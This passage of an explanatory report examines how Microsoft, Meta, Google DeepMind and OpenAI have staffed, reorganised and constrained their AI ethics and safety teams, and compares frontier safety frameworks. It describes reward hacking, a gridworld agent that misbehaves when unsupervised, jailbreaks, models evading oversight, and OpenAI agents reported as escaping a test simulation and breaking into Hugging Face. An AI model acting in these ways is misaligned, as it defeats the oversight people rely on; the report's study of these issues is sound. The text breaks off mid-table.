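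A different Microsoft group, called Ethics and Society, worked directly with product designers. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported in March 2023 that the group had about 30 people at its largest, in 2020, and that Microsoft cut it to about seven in October 2022. In a recording Platformer obtained, a vice-president told the staff that the chief executive and chief technology officer were putting great pressure on teams to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very fast. Microsoft closed the group in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 redundancies.

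Members of Ethics and Society had warned in a memo that an image generator could take business from artists by copying their styles. They suggested blocking the names of living artists, or creating a marketplace that would pay artists when people used their names. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before it began testing the product in several countries. Microsoft said it had changed the tool in response to the memo. Both accounts may be true, since Microsoft could have made other changes.

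Microsoft continued its work on responsible AI after closing the group. In its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), Microsoft counted more than 400 people doing such work at the end of 2023, over half of them full-time, and more than 900 cases submitted for sensitive-use review since 2019, including about 300 in 2023. So the central office grew while Microsoft removed the people who worked alongside designers. The office can enforce rules more consistently, but a rule usually exists only for a problem that someone has already noticed, and the group's role was to notice new ones.

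### Facebook's Responsible AI team

Facebook restricted its ethics staff mainly by limiting the subjects they could study. Its Responsible AI team grew out of a group the company started in 2018. Karen Hao investigated the team for MIT Technology Review in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (2021). The team worked mainly on bias and built Fairness Flow, a tool engineers could use to measure whether a model was less accurate for some groups of people than for others.

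Hao argued that this work was useful but addressed the wrong problem. Facebook used AI to choose which posts people saw, and the system favoured posts that got a strong reaction. Critics thought this spread false and extreme material. The Responsible AI team's job didn't include changing that system, and Hao reported that Facebook's leaders had repeatedly weakened other staff's proposals when they might reduce activity on the site. Facebook disputed this account and pointed out that separate integrity teams, with far more people, dealt with misinformation. That is a fair answer to the complaint that one team ignored the subject, but it doesn't address the claim that managers rejected changes that would have slowed growth.

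The team had limited authority even on its own subject. Engineers could generally choose whether to use Fairness Flow, and The Verge, citing Business Insider, reported in 2023 that the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length before it could act. Layoffs had already shrunk the team when Meta, as the company was by then called, broke it up in November 2023. Most members moved to the generative AI products group and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would keep supporting responsible development across the company.

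Meta's reason for the change, like the case for absorbing DeepMind's ethics unit, was that specialists do more good when they work close to a product. The risk is that they then report to someone whose job is to ship that product. NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta also planned to let AI carry out up to 90% of its privacy and social risk reviews. Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex ones. That could work well if the software can recognise new kinds of problems, which even experienced reviewers have found difficult.

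### What ethics staff told researchers

Company reports give the number of reviews but not what happened in them. Several academics have tried to find out by interviewing the staff.

*Owning Ethics* (2019), by Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd, examined the work of "ethics owners", employees whose companies had made them responsible for ethics, often without clear authority. It found that these employees had to fit their work into three beliefs common in Silicon Valley: that the cleverest engineers are the best people to solve a problem, that most problems have a technical solution, and that a company can do only what the market rewards. Ethics owners could therefore get support for a checklist or a software tool quite easily, but it was much harder for them to argue that the company shouldn't build something.

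Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021). Most described responsible AI work that began after bad publicity or outside pressure. Their employers rarely counted this work when assessing performance, so people did it in addition to their normal jobs. It depended on a few determined individuals and might stop if one of them left. The interviewees wanted clear responsibility for decisions and reviews that started before a product was nearly finished.

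Sanna Ali and colleagues reported similar frustrations in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), which drew on interviews with about 25 people doing this work at technology companies. Product teams cared most about launch dates, so an ethics worker who found a problem late was asking colleagues to delay a launch. Managers rewarded measurable results, and ethical improvements were hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the personal relationships that ethics staff relied on to hear about projects. Raising a concern could damage a career, and people from minorities felt this risk most.

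Employees outside ethics teams also see ethical problems. *It's about power?* (2023), by David Gray Widder and colleagues, gathered concerns from 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees, mostly people who build software. Many had recognised an ethical problem without any training in principles, but lacked the power to do anything about it or couldn't afford to lose their jobs. This suggests a limit to programmes such as Google's, which had trained more than 32,000 employees in its AI Principles by 2022, because training helps most when ignorance is the obstacle.

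Interviews are good evidence of how a process works from the inside, and these studies had very similar findings even though different researchers did them over several years. But they can't be used to measure how often ethics staff stop a product. People who agree to be interviewed may be unusually frustrated or unusually committed. Because the researchers promised anonymity, readers usually can't compare an interviewee's account with the company's, and current employees may leave out details that would identify them. Staff may also forget the easy cases, where a colleague accepted a suggestion and nobody had to escalate it.

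The two kinds of evidence would complement each other if companies published more. Without naming customers, Google or Microsoft could report how many reviews ended in refusal, how many refusals executives reversed, and how long before launch each review began. A researcher could then ask staff about the reversals, and we would know whether Bard was an exception.

### Google moves its responsibility staff out of DeepMind

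Ali and colleagues' point about reorganisations applies particularly well to Google, which has moved its reviewers and responsible AI researchers several times and given a different explanation each time.

| Date | What Google moved | Google's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | The Responsible Innovation team, into the Office of Compliance and Integrity | More centralised governance |
| Early 2024 | About 90% of that team, into trust and safety, part of global affairs | To put the work at the centre of trust and safety |
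| April 2024 | Responsible AI teams in Google Research, into Google DeepMind | To be near the people building models |
| September 2026 | About 90 responsibility staff at Google DeepMind, into global affairs | To bring the responsibility teams closer together |

The first move, described in Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022), seems to have been mostly administrative. The break-up in early 2024 was more disruptive. Gennai left the team suddenly, and Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reported that employees didn't know how reviews would continue. Google said the work would go on. Digital Watch also noted that most teams had never had to consult the reviewers, although Google had written that it reviewed all generative AI projects. Three months after the break-up, Google's *Building for our AI future* announced that the research teams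 would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled".

In August 2026 Google told about 90 people at Google DeepMind that they would move from the lab to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Erin Woo of The Wall Street Journal saw the internal email, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). The team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect users. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the move to early September and described it as part of a wider reorganisation.

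Staff told their managers that they would lose independence and see less of what the Gemini teams were building. DIGITIMES reported a fear that they would become worse at spotting risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in Google DeepMind, and Google refused. Google said its responsibility teams could better shape safety across all its models and products if they worked closely together.

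Google could reasonably defend the transfer, though it doesn't seem to have done so. Companies usually keep auditors out of the department they audit, and at Google DeepMind the testers worked in the same organisation as the people who wanted to release the model. Since the transfer, the testers no longer depend on the lab for promotion. A team that covers every product may also catch problems that appear only when a model is built into another product, such as an email program that can send messages by itself.

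But the global affairs staff also have a reason to dislike bad results, because they spend much of their time persuading governments that Google is careful. A test showing that a new model could help build a weapon would make that harder. An auditor normally reports to a board or committee that does not sell products or oppose laws, whereas Google has moved the testers from one department with a stake in the results to another. The loss of access could matter even more, because testers need to try a model early and ask its builders how they trained it.

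The transfer also came at a bad time for trust inside the lab. Three engineers told Fortune that Google DeepMind was losing its separate identity, and one called Hassabis's departure a small step in a continuing trend (*How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling*, 2026). Staff who already believed this had little reason to accept Google's explanation about closer teamwork.

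Google's launch procedure determines whether the testers can still stop a release. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published seven months before the transfer, said that a Launch Review forum inside Google DeepMind approves new models, while other forums and central reviewers handle products. The AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and Alphabet directors, only makes recommendations. In July Helen King, the lab's vice-president of responsibility, told Axios in *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) that if a model reached a critical level of capability without suitable safeguards, "we would not be launching". She said no model had reached that point.

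King's promise is more definite than most of the old principles, but it depends on someone reporting that a model has crossed the line and someone else acting on the report. Since September, the people who run some of the most important tests have worked in a different division from the forum that approves the model. Google could reassure them and the public by confirming that they still see every model before release, that they have a vote in the forum, and that they can take a disagreement to Alphabet's board without asking global affairs first.

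## Technical safety research and the people who do it

Testers can check a model only for dangers that someone knows how to detect. Technical safety researchers look for new ways to detect them and for training methods that produce safer models. OpenAI promised in its Charter to do this research, and DeepMind set up an AGI safety team long before Google sold a chatbot. Both labs still do safety research, but people disagree about whether it has kept pace with the labs' other work and how freely the researchers can say what they find.

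### Four works from 2016 to 2018

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is about accidents in ordinary machine learning rather than superintelligence. It uses the example of a robot that cleans offices. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it (a side effect). If it earns a reward for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision (reward hacking). It can't ask people about every object it finds, so it needs to do the right thing with little guidance (scalable oversight). While trying new methods, it might put a wet mop in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration). Habits that are safe in an office might also be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

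These problems are harder than they look. A designer can penalise the robot for breaking one particular vase but can't list everything else it might damage. Penalising any change to the room doesn't work either, because the robot would then try to stop people from moving things.

A year later, researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI jointly published a partial answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addresses tasks that people can recognise but can't easily define, such as a backflip. A program called an agent tries out actions in a simulation. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second program, now usually called a reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. The agent then trains to earn high scores, which produces new clips for people to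 compare.

If the reward model gives two clips total scores of A and B, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(B)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make these predictions fit people's choices as closely as possible. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do backflips with about an hour of human time. People had to judge less than 1% of what the agents did, but they had to keep comparing clips during training because otherwise an agent could exploit mistakes in the reward model.

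*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) presents eight safety problems as small games on grids of at most 10 by 10 squares. The agent sees a reward in every game, and some games also have a hidden score that records whether it behaved as its designers wanted.

One of these games tests whether an agent behaves the same way when its supervisor is absent. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point for each move. The shortest route crosses a yellow tile. A supervisor is present in some rounds, chosen at random, and the agent can see whether one is there. The agent loses 30 points for stepping on the tile if the supervisor is present, but there is no penalty otherwise. The designers want the agent to avoid the tile in both cases, so a hidden score deducts 30 points whenever the agent steps on it.

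Suppose the detour around the tile takes four extra moves and loses the agent 4 points. Crossing the tile loses it 30 points if the supervisor is present and none if the supervisor is absent, so the agent scores highest by taking the detour when supervised and crossing the tile otherwise. On the hidden score, crossing the tile unsupervised leaves it 26 points worse off than taking the detour. Leike and colleagues trained two recent algorithms on the game for a million moves, and both learned to cross the tile when the supervisor was absent.

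They expected this because neither algorithm could observe the hidden score. They acknowledged that the test could seem unfair, but argued that people will often write rewards that leave something out. They compared the problem to diesel cars that ran differently when they detected an emissions test. The game shows how a system can pass every test and still behave badly afterwards, but not how often real systems will.

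In September 2018 DeepMind's safety researchers started a blog, which Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika (2018), announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. Its first post divided the field into specification, robustness and assurance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines specification as the task of conveying to a system exactly what its designers would like it to do. Robustness means that the system keeps working in unfamiliar conditions or under attack. Assurance means that people can monitor and control the system while it runs. The tile game is a failure of specification, because the reward left out something the designers cared about. Finding out whether a finished system behaves differently when nobody is watching is a problem of assurance.

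### What became ordinary practice

Learning from human preferences was the most successful of these ideas. In 2017 researchers used it to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. Within about five years, labs were using it to turn raw language models into chatbots that follow instructions. Jan Leike, who co-wrote both the preferences paper and the gridworlds paper, had moved to OpenAI and worked on ChatGPT and its predecessor InstructGPT, according to OODA Loop. The method made the products much better, so the labs had a commercial reason to adopt it whatever they had promised.

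The other ideas are mostly still open problems. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, agreed on the 80,000 Hours podcast that current models do a lot of reward hacking, but doesn't think this makes a catastrophe likely. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind* lists teams there for interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and for "amplified oversight", the company's name for helping people supervise systems that are better than they are at a task. Labs now run safety tests on full-sized models in realistic simulations, which is roughly what Leike and colleagues hoped would replace their grids. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from one of these simulations, so safe exploration is now a problem for real systems too.

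Many of these researchers have changed employers. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who led the work on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and Tom Brown, who co-wrote the preferences paper, helped found Anthropic. Leike joined them in 2024. The research they began has continued, much of it at Anthropic, which was founded after DeepMind and OpenAI made their promises.

### Google DeepMind's safety team

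DeepMind's safety group was small in the late 2010s. Eight people wrote the gridworlds paper, including DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. The group's successor, the AGI Safety and Alignment team, grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, as Shah (2024) reported in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*. When a reader asked for the headcount, Shah replied that any number between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on who was included. On these figures, the team had nearly doubled in under two years, from between 16 and 26 people.

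Google DeepMind employed several thousand people by then, so the team was probably no more than 2% of the staff. This share understates the company's safety effort because the count leaves out people who work on the safety of current products and on resistance to attacks. The count is also old. Alex Turner, whose technique for steering a model's internal activity was one of the team's projects in 2024, resigned in June 2026. Three months later Google moved about 90 responsibility staff out of the lab.

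Asked whether the team could veto a model that Sundar Pichai wanted to release, Shah said that "our role is advisory" and that the decision would be Pichai's. Shah would raise a concern with Anca Dragan, a former head of safety who now helps lead post-training for Gemini, the stage in which the lab shapes a model's behaviour. If Dragan agreed, she would recommend against the launch. Shah thought it unhealthy to treat safety staff and the company as adversaries, and described the job as giving decision-makers the right information.

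This arrangement gives the researchers an ally in Dragan, who has influence over how the lab builds its main model. But it depends on who holds which job. Wiblin, who interviewed Shah, dates the recording to December 2025, and Hassabis gave up daily control of the lab eight months later.

In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) wrote that AGI "could be here within the coming years". Google DeepMind's accompanying research plan covers misuse (people deliberately using a model to cause harm), misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend), mistakes and structural risks, and concentrates on the first two. It gives misuse much more attention than the 2018 division did. So the lab has kept its research programme going and broadened it, though how much of the company's money and computing power the programme gets is a separate question.

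### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and made an unusually measurable promise to give it 20% of the computing power the company had secured up to then. The team had four years to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. It hoped to build an AI that could do much of the alignment research itself, which would need a lot of computing power.

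The 20% applied to a fixed amount, the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promise was less generous than it sounded. Suppose that amount was 100 units. The team would be due 20 units over four years, or 5 a year if spread evenly. If OpenAI's total use then grew to 200 units a year, the team's share would be only 2.5%, and OpenAI would still be keeping its promise. It could also have delivered most of the 20 units in the fourth year.

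The team lasted only about ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Goldman (2024) reported, citing Bloomberg, that OpenAI would fold the team's work into wider research. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

Days later Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the company had never delivered it. According to Quartz's summary, OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and the team's allocation had never come close to 20%. OpenAI didn't immediately respond to Quartz. The sources were anonymous and some may have left unhappy, but their accounts matched one another and what Leike had said under his own name.

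In OpenAI's defence, the promise still had more than three years to run, and the company had never published a schedule for meeting it. But OpenAI could easily have disclosed how much computing power the team had received and who would get the remainder after the team closed. Without that information, the reports that OpenAI fell far short are more convincing than the theory that it was saving the computing power for later.

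The team's closure was part of a wider loss of staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI's governance team, estimated in Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) that the number of people working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16 that year. Thirty people would have been about 4% of the roughly 770 employees OpenAI had in late 2023. This is one former employee's count, and it depends on who counts as an AGI safety researcher, but it suggests that OpenAI lost safety researchers faster than it replaced them while the company was growing quickly.

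### Closures and regroupings since 2024

OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised its safety staff since then. Most of the history below comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

| Team | What it did | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling superintelligence | Dissolved, May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Closed when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned, October 2024 |
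| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's mission | Disbanded by February 2026, after 16 months |
| Safety systems | Alignment methods and tests of released models | Placed under a joint head of research and safety, July 2026 |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks | Disbanded in July 2026, according to the Financial Times, which OpenAI denies |

The list makes the decline look steeper than it was. The Next Web calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, but Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes a group of seven people who promoted the company's mission. All seven moved to other teams. Closing the team may have been a bad sign, but it can't have ended much technical research.

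The dispute over whether OpenAI closed its Preparedness team is partly about words. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, first reported the closure based on the Financial Times story, then added OpenAI's denial and admitted that the outlet should have asked for comment beforehand. OpenAI says the team still exists and that the people leading work on cybersecurity, on biology and chemistry, and on AI that improves itself all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Both sides agree that senior staff now divide the work by subject. Someone still needs to examine the risks together, because a model that is fairly good at both hacking and biology might be more dangerous than separate tests of each skill suggest. If Jain does this, OpenAI has kept the most important part of the team's job.

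The departures are harder to explain away. Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor, left in the July reorganisation. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also lists the exits of Joshua Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who stayed less than a year. OpenAI was changing its safety leadership while investigating how its agents had escaped and broken into Hugging Face.

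### The case for spreading safety work around

OpenAI defended its changes much as Meta had defended breaking up its Responsible AI team. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, told staff in July that safety should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind had argued similarly on the 80,000 Hours podcast years earlier, saying that bridge builders don't leave safety to a few specialists because the whole design has to be safe.

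The best evidence for this view is learning from human preferences, which made a difference to hundreds of millions of users only because product teams adopted it. Shah gave another reason in the 80,000 Hours interview. A model such as Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, including speed, languages and following instructions, and improving one can damage the others. A lab can make only a few safety changes at a time, Shah said, and someone outside the product team may not know which ones are feasible.

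Bridge engineers know why bridges fall down and work to building codes that inspectors enforce, but nobody yet knows how to supervise a system much more capable than its supervisors. A product team has little reason to study that question, because this year's product doesn't depend on the answer. Spreading safety staff among product teams therefore suits problems that customers already notice, but is likely to neglect those that will appear only in later models, which OpenAI's Superalignment team was set up to work on.

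Shah shares Hassabis's doubts about binding rules written years in advance. A few years ago many researchers wanted to train models on more writing about alignment, so that the models could help with alignment research. Many now want to remove it from the training data, because a model might learn from it how to play a malicious AI or evade safeguards. A firm promise to include it would now look like a mistake. This is a good argument against promising to use a particular method, but OpenAI had promised computing power, which Leike's team could have used for whichever methods looked best each year.

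### Counting papers, and the rules on publishing them

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted the papers on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80, or two to three a month across the three companies. Strauss and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used a much broader definition of safety and reliability, and covered five companies and six universities from January 2020 to March 2025. Of 9,439 papers on generative AI, 1,178 qualified, about one in eight. They found that the companies had increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing before release, and paid less attention to problems such as bias in systems already in use.

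The two totals differ so much mainly because the researchers counted different things, so neither measures the labs' true output. A count also gives a minor paper the same weight as a breakthrough and omits unpublished work. Shah wrote in 2024 that Google DeepMind usually doesn't publish its applied safety work on Gemini, because most of it applies known techniques. A lab could make its products safer while publishing fewer papers, or publish more papers that its product teams never use.

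Google DeepMind has also made publishing harder. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the lab had added layers of internal review and could hold back generative AI papers it considered strategically important for six months. Researchers told the newspaper that the lab was reluctant to release results that might help competitors or make Gemini look worse than its rivals. They said it had blocked a paper about a weakness in ChatGPT because OpenAI might take it as an attack. A person close to the lab denied that it blocks papers on security flaws, and said it gives the affected companies time to fix the flaws first.

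Safety is a legitimate reason for some secrecy, as OpenAI argued when it held back GPT-2. Shah pointed out that details of tests for chemical and biological weapons could help someone build such weapons, and that some people want labs to guard their technical advances to avoid speeding up a race. But these reasons apply to only some papers, and a company that also wants to protect its products will be tempted to apply them widely. Google DeepMind could exempt alignment and oversight methods from the six-month delay, since other labs may need them for their models as much as Google DeepMind needs them for Gemini.

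### Whether researchers can speak freely

If a lab publishes less, the public depends more on what its researchers are willing to say. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. For many departing employees, the shares were worth far more than their salaries. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and called the clause embarrassing. The company released former employees from the promise.

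The next month, 13 current and former employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six signed anonymously. They argued that whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal acts, whereas many of the risks that worried them weren't yet illegal. They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. They accepted that companies could protect trade secrets.

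The difference between a warning and a leak became important in autumn 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 2 October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported that some of the information might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. A week later, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), gave both sides' accounts.

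OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak reported being told that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that advanced models can still be monitored, and according to the letter had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three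 feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company that lets in an outside investigator needs rules about what its staff hand over, and someone could break one of those rules while sincerely trying to help. But OpenAI has asked the public to trust its investigation without saying which rule the researchers broke or what they disclosed. Google did much the same when it dismissed Margaret Mitchell in 2021. In both cases the remaining staff couldn't tell what was safe to say, which leads cautious people to say less.

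OpenAI could clear up much of this without revealing secrets. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee could read the investigation and publish a short finding on whether the disclosures went beyond what METR needed. METR could confirm whether it received anything outside its agreement with OpenAI.

### The figures that are missing

Three sets of figures would show whether safety research has grown relative to the rest of a lab's work. The first is safety researchers as a share of all research staff each year. Google DeepMind's safety team nearly doubled between the start of 2023 and August 2024, but if the number of people improving Gemini tripled, the team shrank by about a third relative to that group. A lab would need to define "safety researcher" the same way each year, because otherwise it could raise the share by giving existing staff a new title.

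The public record also lacks figures on how often safety staff advised against a release and how often executives overruled them. Google's and Microsoft's reports on their ethics reviews omit similar figures. Zico Kolter's testimony about two delays at OpenAI provides some information, but Shah didn't say how often a recommendation had stopped a launch at Google DeepMind. A low number wouldn't prove that safety staff had little influence, because a team that fixes problems early rarely needs to stop a launch. A record of overruled objections would be much clearer evidence of that.

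Computing power is probably the most important of the three. Shah expects that AI that can speed up capabilities research will speed up safety research about equally, "as long as you're willing to spend compute on it". If that is right, headcounts will matter less each year, and a lab's commitment to safety research will depend on how it divides its chips. A useful figure would separate the share used for safety research from the share used for making products behave well, since learning from human preferences could count as both. OpenAI named such a share in 2023, so it evidently thought it could measure one.

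## Whether today's safety frameworks are firmer than the old principles

In September 2023 Anthropic published a new kind of commitment, a frontier safety framework, in which a company names dangerous levels of AI capability and the safeguards it will require at each. OpenAI followed within months and Google DeepMind in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one.

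A safety framework is a set of conditional promises that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability, the company will take certain precautions before going ahead. Supporters think this is clear progress, because a company can visibly break a conditional promise, whereas hardly anything would count as breaking a principle that AI should benefit society. Critics reply that the companies write the conditions themselves, judge whether a model has met them, and have already rewritten several.

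### From threshold to release at Google DeepMind

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, starts with thresholds called critical capability levels. Each is the minimum capability at which a model without safeguards would pose a heightened risk of severe harm. This version also introduced tracked capability levels, which cover significant but not severe harm.

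| Threshold | What the model can do | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift level 1 | Help people with low to medium resources enough with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation level 1 (exploratory) | Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with the same result | 2+ |
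| ML R&D acceleration level 1 | Speed up AI progress, in actual use, substantially beyond historical rates | 3 |
| ML R&D automation level 1 | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 |
| CBRN uplift (tracked) | Create a material risk of attacks that cause significant harm | None stated |
| Stealth and situational awareness (tracked) | Understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out its undermining human control | None stated |

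The security levels come from a five-step scale by the research organisation RAND. Google added Level 2+, which has extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, using "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close the model is to each critical level. It also sets alert thresholds slightly below these levels, so that a model shouldn't reach one unnoticed between assessments. Google repeats the full assessment for a later version only if that version is so much more capable that the earlier conclusion might no longer hold.

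If tests showed that a new Gemini model had reached CBRN uplift level 1, Google would protect the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, against theft. It would also train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor accounts and fix jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Staff would then test these measures, estimate the remaining risk and write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Google could release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" had agreed.

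Google doesn't identify that body in the framework, and the three-sentence governance section names nobody. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, judged the new version an improvement overall but called this section thin. Google's progress report of early 2026 did name the forum that approves new models, Launch Review.

The test of acceptability is also loose. One factor is what other companies' models can already do, so if a rival has released a similar model with weak safeguards, Google can conclude that its own release would add little risk. This is partly reasonable, because someone who wants help with a weapon will probably choose the least protected model. But if every lab reasons this way, each careless release makes the next one easier to justify. Google can also use weaker security than recommended if it judges its protection adequate, for example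 because other companies protect similar models to the same level.

Google has promised least about the final step, publication. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, Google "aims" to share relevant information with governments where this would help. It does not promise in the framework to publish test results.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta do differently

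OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The new version covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, with two levels for each, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. For misuse, Google requires deployment safeguards only for external release, so OpenAI's rule can apply earlier.

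OpenAI is also clearer about who decides. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can overrule them. The leaders may also decide without the advisory group. But outsiders at least know whom to ask about a decision, and the committee's chair has testified about two delays the committee had requested.

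Meta's framework of February 2025 starts with disasters and works back to how each might happen and which abilities would make it possible. One example, quoted by Stelling, Murray and colleagues in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025, revised 2026), is an AI that breaks into a company's well-defended network from start to finish without human help. This detail lets readers see what Meta is worried about. But the threshold applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" the scenario, so a company that reached the same capability second could argue that its model didn't uniquely enable it.

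The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and one automated research. Version 3.0 set the research threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic asks developers for a strong argument that a risk is under control rather than a fixed list of controls, which it found too rigid for future models.

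Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the decisions and must promptly share them with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If their main reason for going ahead is that rivals' models are already risky, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve. Google allows the same argument but has no comparable check.

### A 2018 principle beside a 2026 threshold

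Google's 2018 AI Principles included the aim that AI should "be built and tested for safety". Comparing this aim with one of the company's current thresholds shows how the answers to the first section's six questions have changed.

| Question | Safety principle, 2018 | CBRN uplift level 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | Nothing in particular, since it covers all Google's AI | A model that gives people with modest resources enough help to add severe expected harm |
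| What action does it require? | "Strong" safety practices, and tests "in appropriate cases" | Safeguards, a safety case and approval before external release |
| Who decides whether it applies? | Google | Google, through a body it doesn't name |
| Who outside can check? | Nobody | Testers whom Google invites, and readers of whatever it publishes |
| What does breaking it cost? | Bad publicity | Bad publicity, and possible fines where a law covers frameworks |
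| How can Google change it? | At any time, by any procedure | At any time, though it reviews the text yearly and dates each version |

Today's frameworks are much clearer than the old principles about what triggers a commitment and what the lab must then do. Nobody could have proved that Google's practices in 2019 weren't "strong", but releasing a model that had reached the CBRN level without a safety case would be a plain breach. The frameworks are hardly better on who decides. Outsiders can check more than before, mainly because of what Google now chooses to publish.

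The threshold also covers much less than the old document did. It concerns what outsiders might do with a model, or what the model might do by itself. It does not limit what Google agrees to do for a customer, so a model could pass every assessment and still help the Pentagon choose targets. Although the frameworks succeed the old safety principle, nothing has replaced the bans on weapons and surveillance, which Google deleted on 4 February 2025, the same day it published version 2.0 of its framework.

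### How much the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues, of the research group SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria were grouped under four headings of equal weight. On each criterion a company could get 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, and wording such as "we will" earned more than "we may consider". One researcher made the first scores for three headings and another for the fourth, governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. They published over 100,000 words of reasoning for the 780 individual scores.

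| Company | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Finding risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
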